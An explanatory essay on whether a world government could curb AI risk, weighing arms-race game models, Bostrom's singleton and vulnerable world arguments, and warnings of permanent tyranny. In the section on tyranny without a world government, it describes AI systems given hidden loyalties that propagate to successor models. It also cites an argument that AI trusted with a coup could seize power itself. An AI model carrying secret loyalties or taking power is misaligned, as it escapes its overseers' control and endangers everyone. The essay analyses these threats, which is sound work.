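A fuller version of the earlier game between two developers shows how this can trap two states that both want to survive. The numbers are again invented. Suppose a world that survives the arrival of advanced AI is worth 100 in total. If both states are cautious or both race, they split it evenly. If only one races, it gets 80 and the cautious state gets 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Its probability is zero if neither state races, 15 per cent if one does and 30 per cent if both do.

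If only one state races, it has an 85 per cent chance of getting 80, an average of 68. The cautious state has the same chance of getting 20, an average of 17. If both race, each has a 70 per cent chance of getting 50, an average of 35. The table gives one state's average result.

| This state's choice | The other state is cautious | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 50 | 17 |
| Race | 68 | 35 |

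Each state does better by 18 if it races, whatever the other state does. Both therefore race and end up with 35 each, when mutual caution would have given them 50 each and no risk of catastrophe. This happens even though both governments know the risk exactly and each would gladly accept mutual caution if it could be sure of the other.

If an authority is certain to impose a penalty above 18 on any state that races, caution becomes the better choice whether or not the other state races. With a penalty of 20, a lone racer gets 48, which is less than the 50 it would get from caution. A state facing a racer gets 15 if it races too and 17 if it doesn't.

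The penalty must be much larger if the authority sometimes misses violations, so strong inspection reduces the need for severe punishment. If the authority catches only half of violations, the penalty has to exceed 36 to have the same average effect. The authority also cannot collect a fine after a catastrophe. If a state that races is penalized only if the world survives, the penalty has to exceed about 21 when the other state is cautious and about 26 when both race.

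The result also depends on the level of risk, which experts dispute. Suppose the danger is 40 per cent with one racer and 64 per cent with two. Racing against a cautious rival then yields 48, while mutual caution yields 50, so a state that trusts its rival does better to be cautious. If it expects the rival to race, however, racing yields 18 and caution only 12. These states need reassurance more than threats, and inspectors who can show each side that the other is holding back might be enough. But a government that believes the risk from a lone racer is only 5 per cent will expect 76 from racing alone and race anyway. The case for an authority that can punish is therefore strongest when governments consider the danger modest or cannot agree about it.

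The two states in the example choose only once, but real rivals deal with each other for years and can retaliate if the other cheats. The threat of retaliation sometimes sustains cooperation without any authority above them. It would help less with AI if a single breakthrough gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, because the other side might never get a chance to retaliate.

The game requires reliable enforcement of one rule, even against the strongest states, but not government over everything else. A world government could provide that enforcement, and perhaps a treaty could too, if its members had the will and power to punish a violator.

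### What a singleton could do that rival states could not

Bostrom's case for a singleton covers more than arms races. In the note that introduced the term, Bostrom lists four coordination problems that a world with many independent powers might be unable to solve, and that a good singleton could:

- Arms races may end in enormous destruction or extinction, and they waste resources even if war never comes.
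- A race to colonise space could use up resources that humanity might otherwise have enjoyed for a very long time. Robin Hanson's model of such a race predicts this result in the absence of a singleton.
- A state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive lead in a technology such as superintelligence and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's wealth.
- Competition might push human evolution or culture towards a terrible result that nobody intended. A singleton could change which traits and behaviour succeed.

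The danger of extreme inequality gives people who dislike concentrated power a reason to consider a world authority. Without one, whoever gained a decisive lead in AI might take control of the world on their own terms, forming what Bostrom calls a singleton. He suggests that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits of AI more fairly. The argument is much weaker if AI progresses gradually and several countries keep pace, since nobody then gains the power to rule the rest.

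In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that uncontrolled competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the older way of life, but no one was in a position to choose.

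Something similar could happen with AI. If digital minds did most of the world's work and made most of its decisions, their owners could copy the most productive ones and alter the rest. Digital minds might come to work harder or fear failure more because minds with those traits won more contracts. They might eventually stop being conscious if consciousness were a commercial disadvantage.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. States could achieve the same through very strong cooperation. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a world government has a 30 per cent chance of forming, strong cooperation has a 40 per cent chance if there is no world government, and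 strong defence has a 30 per cent chance if there is neither. The chance that none of the three comes about is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least that high.

World government is only one of the three remedies in this argument, and Assadi doesn't claim that an unchosen future would necessarily be bad. He also warns that trying to prevent such a future may be impractical or create serious risks. His analysis still gives people a reason to take world government seriously, especially if they doubt that states will cooperate or that defence will have the advantage over attack.

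### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, Bostrom asked what sort of world could survive any invention. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

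Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his example, anyone could make a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but curious students would work out what it was hiding, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

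The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

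- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable means of solving global coordination problems, particularly when states see their vital security at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most act largely in their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

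Under this condition, a technology could lead to disaster in several ways. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the few people who want mass destruction could cause it. Other technologies might give powerful states an incentive to cause devastation, for example if whoever struck first in a war could expect to escape retaliation. Others might lead millions of people to each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom also includes accidents, in which a technology has a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated people would miss.

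AI could create more than one of these vulnerabilities. A race to superintelligence is an example of powerful states and companies having dangerous incentives. A cheap system that could guide anyone through making a biological weapon would be more like easy nuclear weapons, and gradual loss of control over AI resembles the worse version of global warming.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. One is to restrict technological development. He thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would do catastrophic harm, though societies can try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Another is to change people's motives. This could help if only a few governments held the dangerous technology, but it would do little if anyone could use it. Even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent,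 because very few people would be needed to cause such destruction with a sufficiently powerful weapon.

That leaves two capacities today's world lacks. States would need preventive policing reliable enough to stop almost any individual or small group from committing a highly destructive act. The world would also need global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when doing so goes against their vital interests. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology.

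To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

How much surveillance a world authority over AI would need depends on who can build dangerous systems. As long as the most advanced systems need enormous data centres, the authority could watch a small number of companies and governments and leave everyone else alone. If people could build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, it would have to watch the general public. Advocates of limited global control therefore have a strong reason to want it early, before effective control requires something closer to the Panopticon.

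Bostrom also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. International agreements can take decades, and one country may back out by the time another agrees. The superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War but still spent trillions of dollars on their arsenals and achieved only limited disarmament. A new vulnerability might leave governments only days or hours to act. He therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He concedes that such "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use those powers.

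Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also warns that intense surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views. A harmful ideology might capture a world government and prevent anyone from trying an alternative, which could end political progress everywhere. He says almost nothing about how to weigh these dangers against the benefits, and he explicitly declines to give an overall verdict. Maxwell Tabarrok's reply, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, disputes the case for global governance.

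Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not show that the world needs a complete world government. The authority would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress the worst arms races and regulate potential black balls, but states could decide most other matters themselves. Bostrom adds that, for this argument, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would do as well as a shared institution. Many people who want the protection would find that hard to accept. For the near future, he suggests partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as tighter checks on people who work in certain biology laboratories.

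### If arms control fails

Brian Tomasik turns to world government because he finds treaties inadequate. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he expects governments to take over advanced AI development, or at least work closely with the companies, once they recognise its importance to national security. International hostility would encourage governments to skimp on safety and build AI as a weapon.

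Arms control, the obvious response, may not work. Tomasik cites the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change that it wanted and could make. The legal scholar John McGinnis doubted that international institutions could verify a ban on AI weapons. Tomasik therefore suggests that global unification may offer the best hope. Nationalism once helped to bind separate regions into countries, and he wonders whether people could redirect the same loyalty towards the whole world. If Americans and Chinese did not care which of their governments won, neither would have a reason to race.

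The argument from weak treaties to world government is uncertain, because states that refuse strong limits on their weapons would also have to agree to give up their independence. Tomasik himself mentions successful bans on several kinds of weapon, including biological and chemical ones. He is also unsure about the common complaint that competition is dangerous because rival teams may keep safety discoveries from each other. They also keep back discoveries that would make AI more powerful, so secrecy might slow the race as well as make it more dangerous.

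Bess is concerned about a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. He thinks people probably could not control the resulting machine or predict what it would do, and he considers it deeply immoral to take this risk with the whole biosphere. He expects a hard takeoff to become much more likely sooner or later if countries keep competing under weak rules, and thinks preventing one becomes more feasible if they gradually build a more cooperative system of global governance. As part of the same effort, he wants much more money and talent to go into making AI stable and obedient.

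A slower takeoff would still require governance. A company or government that alone controlled obedient AGI could use it to suppress rival projects and strengthen its position year after year. Even nuclear weapons might no longer protect other countries, because the AGI could hack their launch systems. A cruel regime could use AGI to watch people so closely that resistance would become almost impossible. Having several competing owners would avoid this monopoly, but Bess warns that balances of power are notoriously unstable.

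Bess doesn't think humanity should rely on the good intentions of whoever builds AGI first, though they offer some protection. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world, which he attributes partly to the character and beliefs of its leaders. OpenAI's founders wanted to share AGI widely and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building it first, but a less scrupulous team could refuse to make that promise. Without effective global regulation, nobody could stop that team from building AGI first.

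A world authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI development would also hold enormous power, particularly if it controlled AGI. To address this, Bess proposes building the authority gradually, through closer regulatory cooperation and then collective security. He allows a long time for this. His fictional story about a world security system that stops a rogue government from building a superintelligence is set in 2109.

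## Would a world government become a permanent tyranny?

A world authority that could stop the United States or China from building dangerous AI could probably also stop anyone from removing it from power. If its rulers became tyrants, their subjects would have no foreign army to free them and no other country to escape to. Some writers on global risk think this danger could outweigh whatever protection a world government offered.

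### How tyrannies have ended

Bostrom's 2005 note on the singleton describes its disadvantages as well as its advantages. An ordinary state can turn bad too, but with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket," he writes, so if it turns bad, the whole civilisation does too.

A badly governed state today faces pressure from outside. Its rivals may overtake it or invade, and some of its people may leave. Technology from elsewhere eventually reaches it, and the example of more successful countries may inspire its people to reform or overthrow their government. None of this could happen under a single world government. Bostrom adds that a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every challenge from within.

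The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also stresses that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government by emigrating. It supports globalisation and objects only to putting the world under one political authority, so its case does not depend on nationalism.

The economist Bryan Caplan developed the argument furthest in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to change how people think and behave, which takes terror on an enormous scale. Caplan asked why the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century still ended fairly soon, and whether this was luck.

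Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years because foreign armies defeated it. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened only under new leaders. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of his slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become effectively private. The Soviet Union fell apart after its leaders chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who turned out to be a reformer.

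Caplan argues that these systems collapsed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve them, not because the systems did not work, as is commonly believed. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders knew that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to have seen this for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system.

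A totalitarian regime can isolate its country, as North Korea and communist Albania did, so that its officials do not see better societies abroad and begin to doubt their own. But it then cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind a rival.

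Caplan admits that he has few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. His account also applies only to totalitarian regimes. Ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted much longer, and he notes that many give their citizens a reasonable life, so contact with foreigners does those governments little harm. A world government that became authoritarian but not totalitarian might be harder to remove than a totalitarian one, but much less terrible to live under.

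### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated the risk that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition; everything he knew at the time | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
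| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The estimates for genetic screening differ because parents want many different things for their children, whereas a government might use it to breed conformity. The number of countries makes a much larger difference. In Caplan's view, a single world state is 250 times as likely to lead to lasting totalitarianism as a world that keeps all its countries.

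These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter. If unification carries a 25 per cent risk and every other outcome at least 0.1 per cent, an overall risk of 5 per cent implies at most a 20 per cent chance of unification. Yet he writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the overall risk should be above 12.5 per cent. He could mean a world government that leaves many countries formally independent, but he doesn't say so. He offers the numbers to make disagreements clearer and doesn't claim that anyone has definitive ones.

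Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government will begin as a democracy, because countries will not accept one otherwise. His 25 per cent is therefore already an estimate of the chance that a democratic world government would become totalitarian.

### What AI could add

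Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because they could already suppress dissent without it. After Stalin's death, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan saw a greater danger to such regimes in an official who hides his doubts and rises to the top. He thought brain scans, psychiatric drugs or genetic selection might eventually remove this danger, and that much longer human lifespans could postpone succession almost indefinitely.

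Advanced AI could also weaken a ruler's dependence on other people, which is another check on tyranny. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to run the economy. All of them have some power to refuse. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed one person, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. The ruler could even replace the people who had helped to seize power.

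AI might also keep a tyranny's policies in place after a change of leader. Forethought warns that rulers could use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. A successor like Khrushchev or Gorbachev could not then change course, because the systems would enforce the old policy without his agreement.

Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning and designing weapons, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Until both exist, even a world government would depend on a very large number of police and officials, and some of them would refuse to carry out atrocities. A tyranny is much more likely to be permanent if machines enforce its orders.

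### How a world government could fail without a tyrant

Robin Hanson's worries about decay, civilisational suicide and a ban on settling space do not require a cruel ruler.

*Will World Government Rot?* contrasts systems that improve over time, such as ecosystems and competitive industries, with others that decay. As programmers add features to a large piece of software, its parts become so entangled that each further change takes more work, and eventually someone has to rewrite it. Legal systems become more complex in a similar way. Older companies grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate much less, and empires rise and fall.

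When a company or an empire decays, others can take its place, but a decaying world government would have no outsiders to replace it. Hanson thinks a milder form of global government already exists in fields such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, because policymakers around the world increasingly belong to one community and hesitate to depart from its consensus. He leaves open whether global institutions must decay, and asks whether simple ones with few connections between their parts might avoid it.

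His analogies don't show whether a world government would decay, or how quickly. Decay could also weaken a tyranny enough for people to overthrow it. But the collapse of a government that everyone depended on might itself be a catastrophe.

The risk that a civilisation will destroy itself accumulates over time. Suppose a world government has a 1 per cent chance each century of adopting a policy that destroys civilisation. Its chance of avoiding this for 10,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If ten independent civilisations faced the same risk, the loss of one would leave the other nine, provided that the destruction did not spread. Today it could spread, because a nuclear power could destroy much of the world along with itself. A world government that disarmed the nuclear powers would remove this danger, but a destructive policy of its own could then end civilisation everywhere.

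A ban on settling space would make these problems harder to escape. Rulers who wanted to stay supreme would have a reason to prevent independent colonies, even though colonies could preserve humanity if Earth's government failed.

Hanson considers a competent world government more worrying than an incompetent one. *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that weak government left past societies with much competition, which kept their cultures suited to survival. A government good enough to manage without competition could let its culture drift into dysfunction. Hanson expects some places to use more competent government well and others to use it badly. He expects the successful places to win in the long run, after a possibly painful transition, but a world government would leave no other places to win if it failed.

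Hanson, a libertarian-leaning economist, thinks even the United States has too much government. He considers coordination problems less severe, and existing governments less able to solve them, than many people do. He says his position is not mainly a moral one. He admits that if futarchy, his proposed system of government, worked as well as he hopes, societies would choose to have much more government.

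### Could a world government make extinction more likely?

Tabarrok argues that empowering a global government "likely increases existential risk overall", so even people who care only about survival should reject the idea. He is replying to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, particularly the global surveillance system Bostrom used to illustrate it.

Tabarrok compares a global surveillance state to a powerful AI. Whatever its goal, the state must stay in power to achieve it, so it has a reason to suppress dissent. It might blame unpopular groups for its failures. It would also have a reason to block harmless technologies that could create new centres of power. Trade and industry once did this by enriching people who then demanded a share of the landowners' influence. In many of the deadliest events in history, governments killed or starved their own people, and a world government could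 do so on a larger scale.

A world government might also develop the technologies it was supposed to restrain, because it would need powerful weapons to stop regions from breaking away and advanced AI to monitor billions of people. Uniting the world under one government would not necessarily end war, since some of the deadliest wars, including the American Civil War, were fought within one country.

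A world government might also fail to use its powers to protect people. Tabarrok points out that governments already subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because small groups benefit while everyone else bears the cost. A faction that captured a world government could likewise profit from a dangerous technology while exposing everyone to the risk.

Much of this argument applies to a state that watches everybody indefinitely, but it applies less to an authority that only inspects data centres and controls advanced chips, perhaps for a limited period. Tabarrok accepts that more moderate international policing of dangerous technologies could reduce risk, and he cites the agreements and monitoring that have restrained nuclear weapons. He doesn't estimate how much risk a world government would add or remove, so his conclusion about the overall risk depends on his judgement of how governments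 behave.

Caplan's history gives some support to both sides. Totalitarian governments have often missed disasters because people were afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin developed nuclear weapons remarkably quickly once he made them his priority. A tyrannical world government might therefore be effective against rogue AI developers, because it would be looking for them, but slow to learn that its own AI systems had become dangerous.

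### Thiel's warning about fear

Peter Thiel is mainly concerned with how a world government could come to power. In a 2023 Oxford talk, he suggested that people should perhaps fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that one-world governance was people's "default political solution" to existential risks, as quoted in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*.

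He expanded on this in four lectures in San Francisco that autumn. In his scenario, as Au-Yeung (2025) describes it, nuclear war, environmental disaster, engineered bioweapons and AI-guided killer robots threaten humanity, and a world government forms by promising peace and safety. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, Thiel explained that he sees the Antichrist as someone who seeks to dominate the world through such a state. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures surprisingly libertarian.

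Thiel also thinks caution does great harm even if no world government follows. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) summarises his view that fear of growth, and the regulation it produced, have held back technology since the 1970s, with computing and AI among the few exceptions. The forum post *EA as Antichrist* reconstructs the rest of his reasoning: stagnation leads to conflict because people fight over limited resources, and AI appears to be the only near-term source of growth, so society should accept more risk from it.

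Caplan made a similar but secular argument in 2008. He warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the justification for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. His example was a global environmental agency. Because environmental policy affects the whole economy, an agency strong enough to do its job would end up making many of the decisions that countries now make for themselves. An AI agency might expand in the same way as more of the economy came to depend on AI. However, Caplan accepted that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

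Events so far give little support to Thiel's prediction. As alarm about AI grew in 2026, the leading companies asked for weaker global institutions than OpenAI had proposed in 2023, and the US government rejected even a global agency. A disaster could change this quickly. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both grew out of world wars.

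Thiel returned to the argument in print in 2026, and Fortune (2026) objected that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His interest in avoiding regulation is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that fear could never lead to a world state.

### How much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting?

These objections show that a world government might be dangerous. Whether it would be too dangerous depends on how the risk of tyranny compares with the risk of catastrophe. The forum essay *Singleton* frames the choice this way, and a simple calculation makes the comparison explicit.

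On a scale where human extinction is 0 and a good future is 1, a permanent tyranny has some value v. If v is 0.5, the tyranny is half as good as a good future. If v is 0, it is as bad as extinction, and if v is negative, it is worse.

Now suppose a world government reduces the chance of extinction by r and increases the chance of permanent tyranny by t. Preventing extinction gains r, because it replaces futures worth 0 with futures worth 1. The added tyranny replaces futures worth 1 with futures worth v, so it loses t(1 − v). The world government is worth having only if

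r > t(1 − v).

If a world government cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by 8, whether it was worth having would depend on how bad the tyranny would be compared with extinction.

| Value of the tyranny (v) | Extinction risk the government must remove | Net result if it removes 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 points | Gain of 6 |
| 0 | 8 points | Gain of 2 |
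| −0.25 | 10 points | No gain or loss |
| −1 | 16 points | Loss of 6 |

Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about world government. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make v negative. He also describes a gentler possibility, in which drugs or genetic engineering make people want to obey their government. Some would consider that life much better than extinction, while others would think it had lost almost everything that makes life valuable.

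Caplan puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism at 25 per cent with one country and 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, so by his estimates a world government would add about 25 percentage points of risk. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce extinction risk by more than that to be worthwhile. Even eliminating the 10 to 20 per cent risk that Geoffrey Hinton sees in AI would not be enough.

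That comparison may be too harsh, because Caplan's tyranny only has to last a thousand years. Someone who expects humanity to survive for millions of years might see a temporary tyranny as a terrible episode in a mostly good future, with v close to 1. That person would care most about the smaller chance that the tyranny would never end.

### Could good design keep the risk low?

Bostrom answers his own objection by arguing that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different kinds of society within it. In a federation, people could move from a badly governed region to a better one, and regions could learn from one another. This would restore some of the pressures that now restrain bad governments.

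A federation would offer less protection against the central government itself. A bad central government could abolish the regions' freedoms, and the regions could resist only if they had kept enough military force of their own. But a region with that much force could also defy the central government's rules on AI. If the United States joined and kept its present army, the federation might be unable to stop an American AI project.

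Control over automated weapons may matter more than the number of regions. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties. A world government could adopt the same rules, and perhaps set its own expiry date or weight its members' votes, but its leaders might later ignore these limits.

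History gives some reason for hope. *Singleton* tentatively concludes from past regimes that dictatorships are not very stable, and that democracies seldom deteriorate severely after their first few generations of leaders. Britain has remained democratic despite its many surveillance cameras. The period after a violent change of government seems particularly dangerous, which favours a world government that countries join gradually and by consent.

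All modern democracies developed alongside other countries. The essay asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had been unable to leave. Tokugawa Japan was isolated but not a democracy, and there are no good examples of a large, isolated, modern democracy.

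The same essay warns that showing one design to be safer than another may not settle whether to create a world government at all. Suppose the government would reduce extinction risk by 10 percentage points, and tyranny is as bad as extinction. A federal constitution would then change the decision only if it brought the added risk of tyranny from above 10 points to below. If it cut that risk from 8 points to 4, the government would be safer but was already worth creating. If it cut the risk from 30 points to 15, the government would still be too dangerous.

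### Tyranny without a world government

In the formula, t is the difference between the risk of tyranny with a world government and the risk without one. A world of separate states could also produce a global tyranny if one company or country gained a decisive lead in AI.

Forethought describes several ways this might begin. A president could insist that military robots obey his orders, even illegal ones. The head of an AI company could replace staff with obedient AI systems and have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems could build others with the same hidden loyalty, eventually including ones the armed forces use. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems might also use them to design new weapons or to hack and take over military robots. Coup plotters might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

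If AI gave one country extreme dominance over the others, whoever seized power there might be able to control the whole world. Bostrom raised this possibility with Caplan, who thought it highly implausible because he expected modern communications to spread a breakthrough before its discoverers could use it to reshape world politics. His argument is more convincing if AI advances gradually than if it improves itself so quickly that competitors cannot catch up.

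The difference could reverse the earlier result. Suppose the risk of permanent tyranny is 12 per cent with a world government and 4 per cent without one, so t is 8 points. If a closer look at AI-enabled coups raises the risk without one to 10 per cent, t falls to 2 points. Even if tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, relative to a good future, a world government would then have to remove only 4 points of extinction risk to be worth creating, instead of 16. If the risk without a world government is above 12 per cent, creating one makes tyranny less likely.

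Forethought considers coups significantly more likely if only one project develops the most advanced AI, and it advises governments to avoid such centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. A world government that ran the only AGI project would give its leaders, or anyone who overthrew them, the capabilities a coup would require. An authority that limited everyone's AI training but did not build advanced AI itself would be less dangerous in this respect.

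The risk of tyranny also overlaps with the risk of losing control of AI. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take power from them, because they would have to trust it with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. A world government that relied on AI to police its citizens could face the same problem, and that AI might bring back part of the extinction risk the government had removed.

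### Deciding with uncertain estimates

Nobody can calculate the probability of permanent tyranny from past cases, because there has never been a world government. Caplan's 25 per cent is an informed guess, and someone more impressed by the record of stable democracies might choose 2 per cent. If tyranny is as bad as extinction and a world government would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points, which is also a guess, then a world government would be worthwhile at 2 per cent but not at 25.

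This uncertainty gives people some reason to wait. If governments decline to create a world state now, they can change their minds later, whereas they might never be able to abolish one that had become a tyranny. But waiting keeps the choice open only if humanity survives and no company or country takes over the world first. The sooner someone expects AI to make extinction or such a takeover possible, the weaker this reason for waiting becomes.

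## Could a world government be built in time, and would it work?

Weighing tyranny against extinction matters only if governments could create a world government. People who call one infeasible may mean that the most powerful states will never consent to it, that they will consent too late, or that the government they create will be incompetent. Each claim could be true without the others. A world government that every country freely joined in 2150 might be competent, but it would come too late to stop anyone from building a superintelligence in 2035.

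### Why the leading AI states have most to lose

In principle, one country could create a world government by conquering the rest. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks this impossible because oceans make it too hard to project military power around the world. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, space weapons and cyberwarfare have weakened that barrier.

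Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle to conquest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a country with a huge advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan. Bess, by contrast, thought AGI might hack launch systems. If Fearon is right, a world government would need the consent of both the United States and China.

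The United States and China would also give up the most. They dominate AI development, but the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China 17 per cent. In a world parliament with seats allocated by population, the United States would give up control of most of the leading AI companies in return for about one vote in 24. With one vote for each country, as in the UN General Assembly, it would have one in 193. Votes weighted by wealth would suit both countries better but would give other countries less reason to join.

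A rough model shows when they might still agree. As in the earlier game, a safe world is worth 100, the winner of an AI race gets 80 and the loser gets 20. Suppose the leading country has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing is worth 0.7 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 43, to the leader. By the same calculation, it is worth about 27 to the rival. Each country will accept a world government only if its share of the 100 is larger than what it expects from racing.

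| What the two governments believe | Leader's minimum share | Rival's minimum share | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader has a 70% chance of winning; the risk of catastrophe is 30% | 43 | 27 | Yes, and an equal split would do |
| The leader has a 70% chance of winning; the risk is 10% | 56 | 34 | Yes, but not on an equal split |
| Each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning; the risk is 10% | 56 | 56 | No, because the shares add up to more than 100 |

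The numbers are invented, but the example shows that beliefs can rule out a deal that would benefit both sides. If two governments each expect to win and consider the danger small, neither can offer terms the other would accept. In the same collection, Karl Mueller makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do.

Even a generous offer might not persuade the leader, because once a country has given up its army, it cannot stop the world government from reducing its share later. A treaty is easier to accept, since a member can usually leave.

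Chatham House, a British research institute, adds reasons specific to each country. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little by letting foreigners do so. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Many other countries have less to lose, but they depend on American or Chinese technology and worry more about keeping access to it than about restricting it. A world government formed without the United States and China would have authority over little of the world's advanced AI.

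### What governments have said and done

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. Trump repeated this at the General Assembly a year later. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" and said "we have to watch it".

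The UN has not tried to take control of AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence about civilian uses of AI without prescribing policy. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. Neither can give orders to a state. Even so, the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's members in the Assembly in February 2026. Chatham House doubts that the UN could do much more, because the UN generally cannot override its members on technology and its reliance on consensus tends to weaken their agreements.

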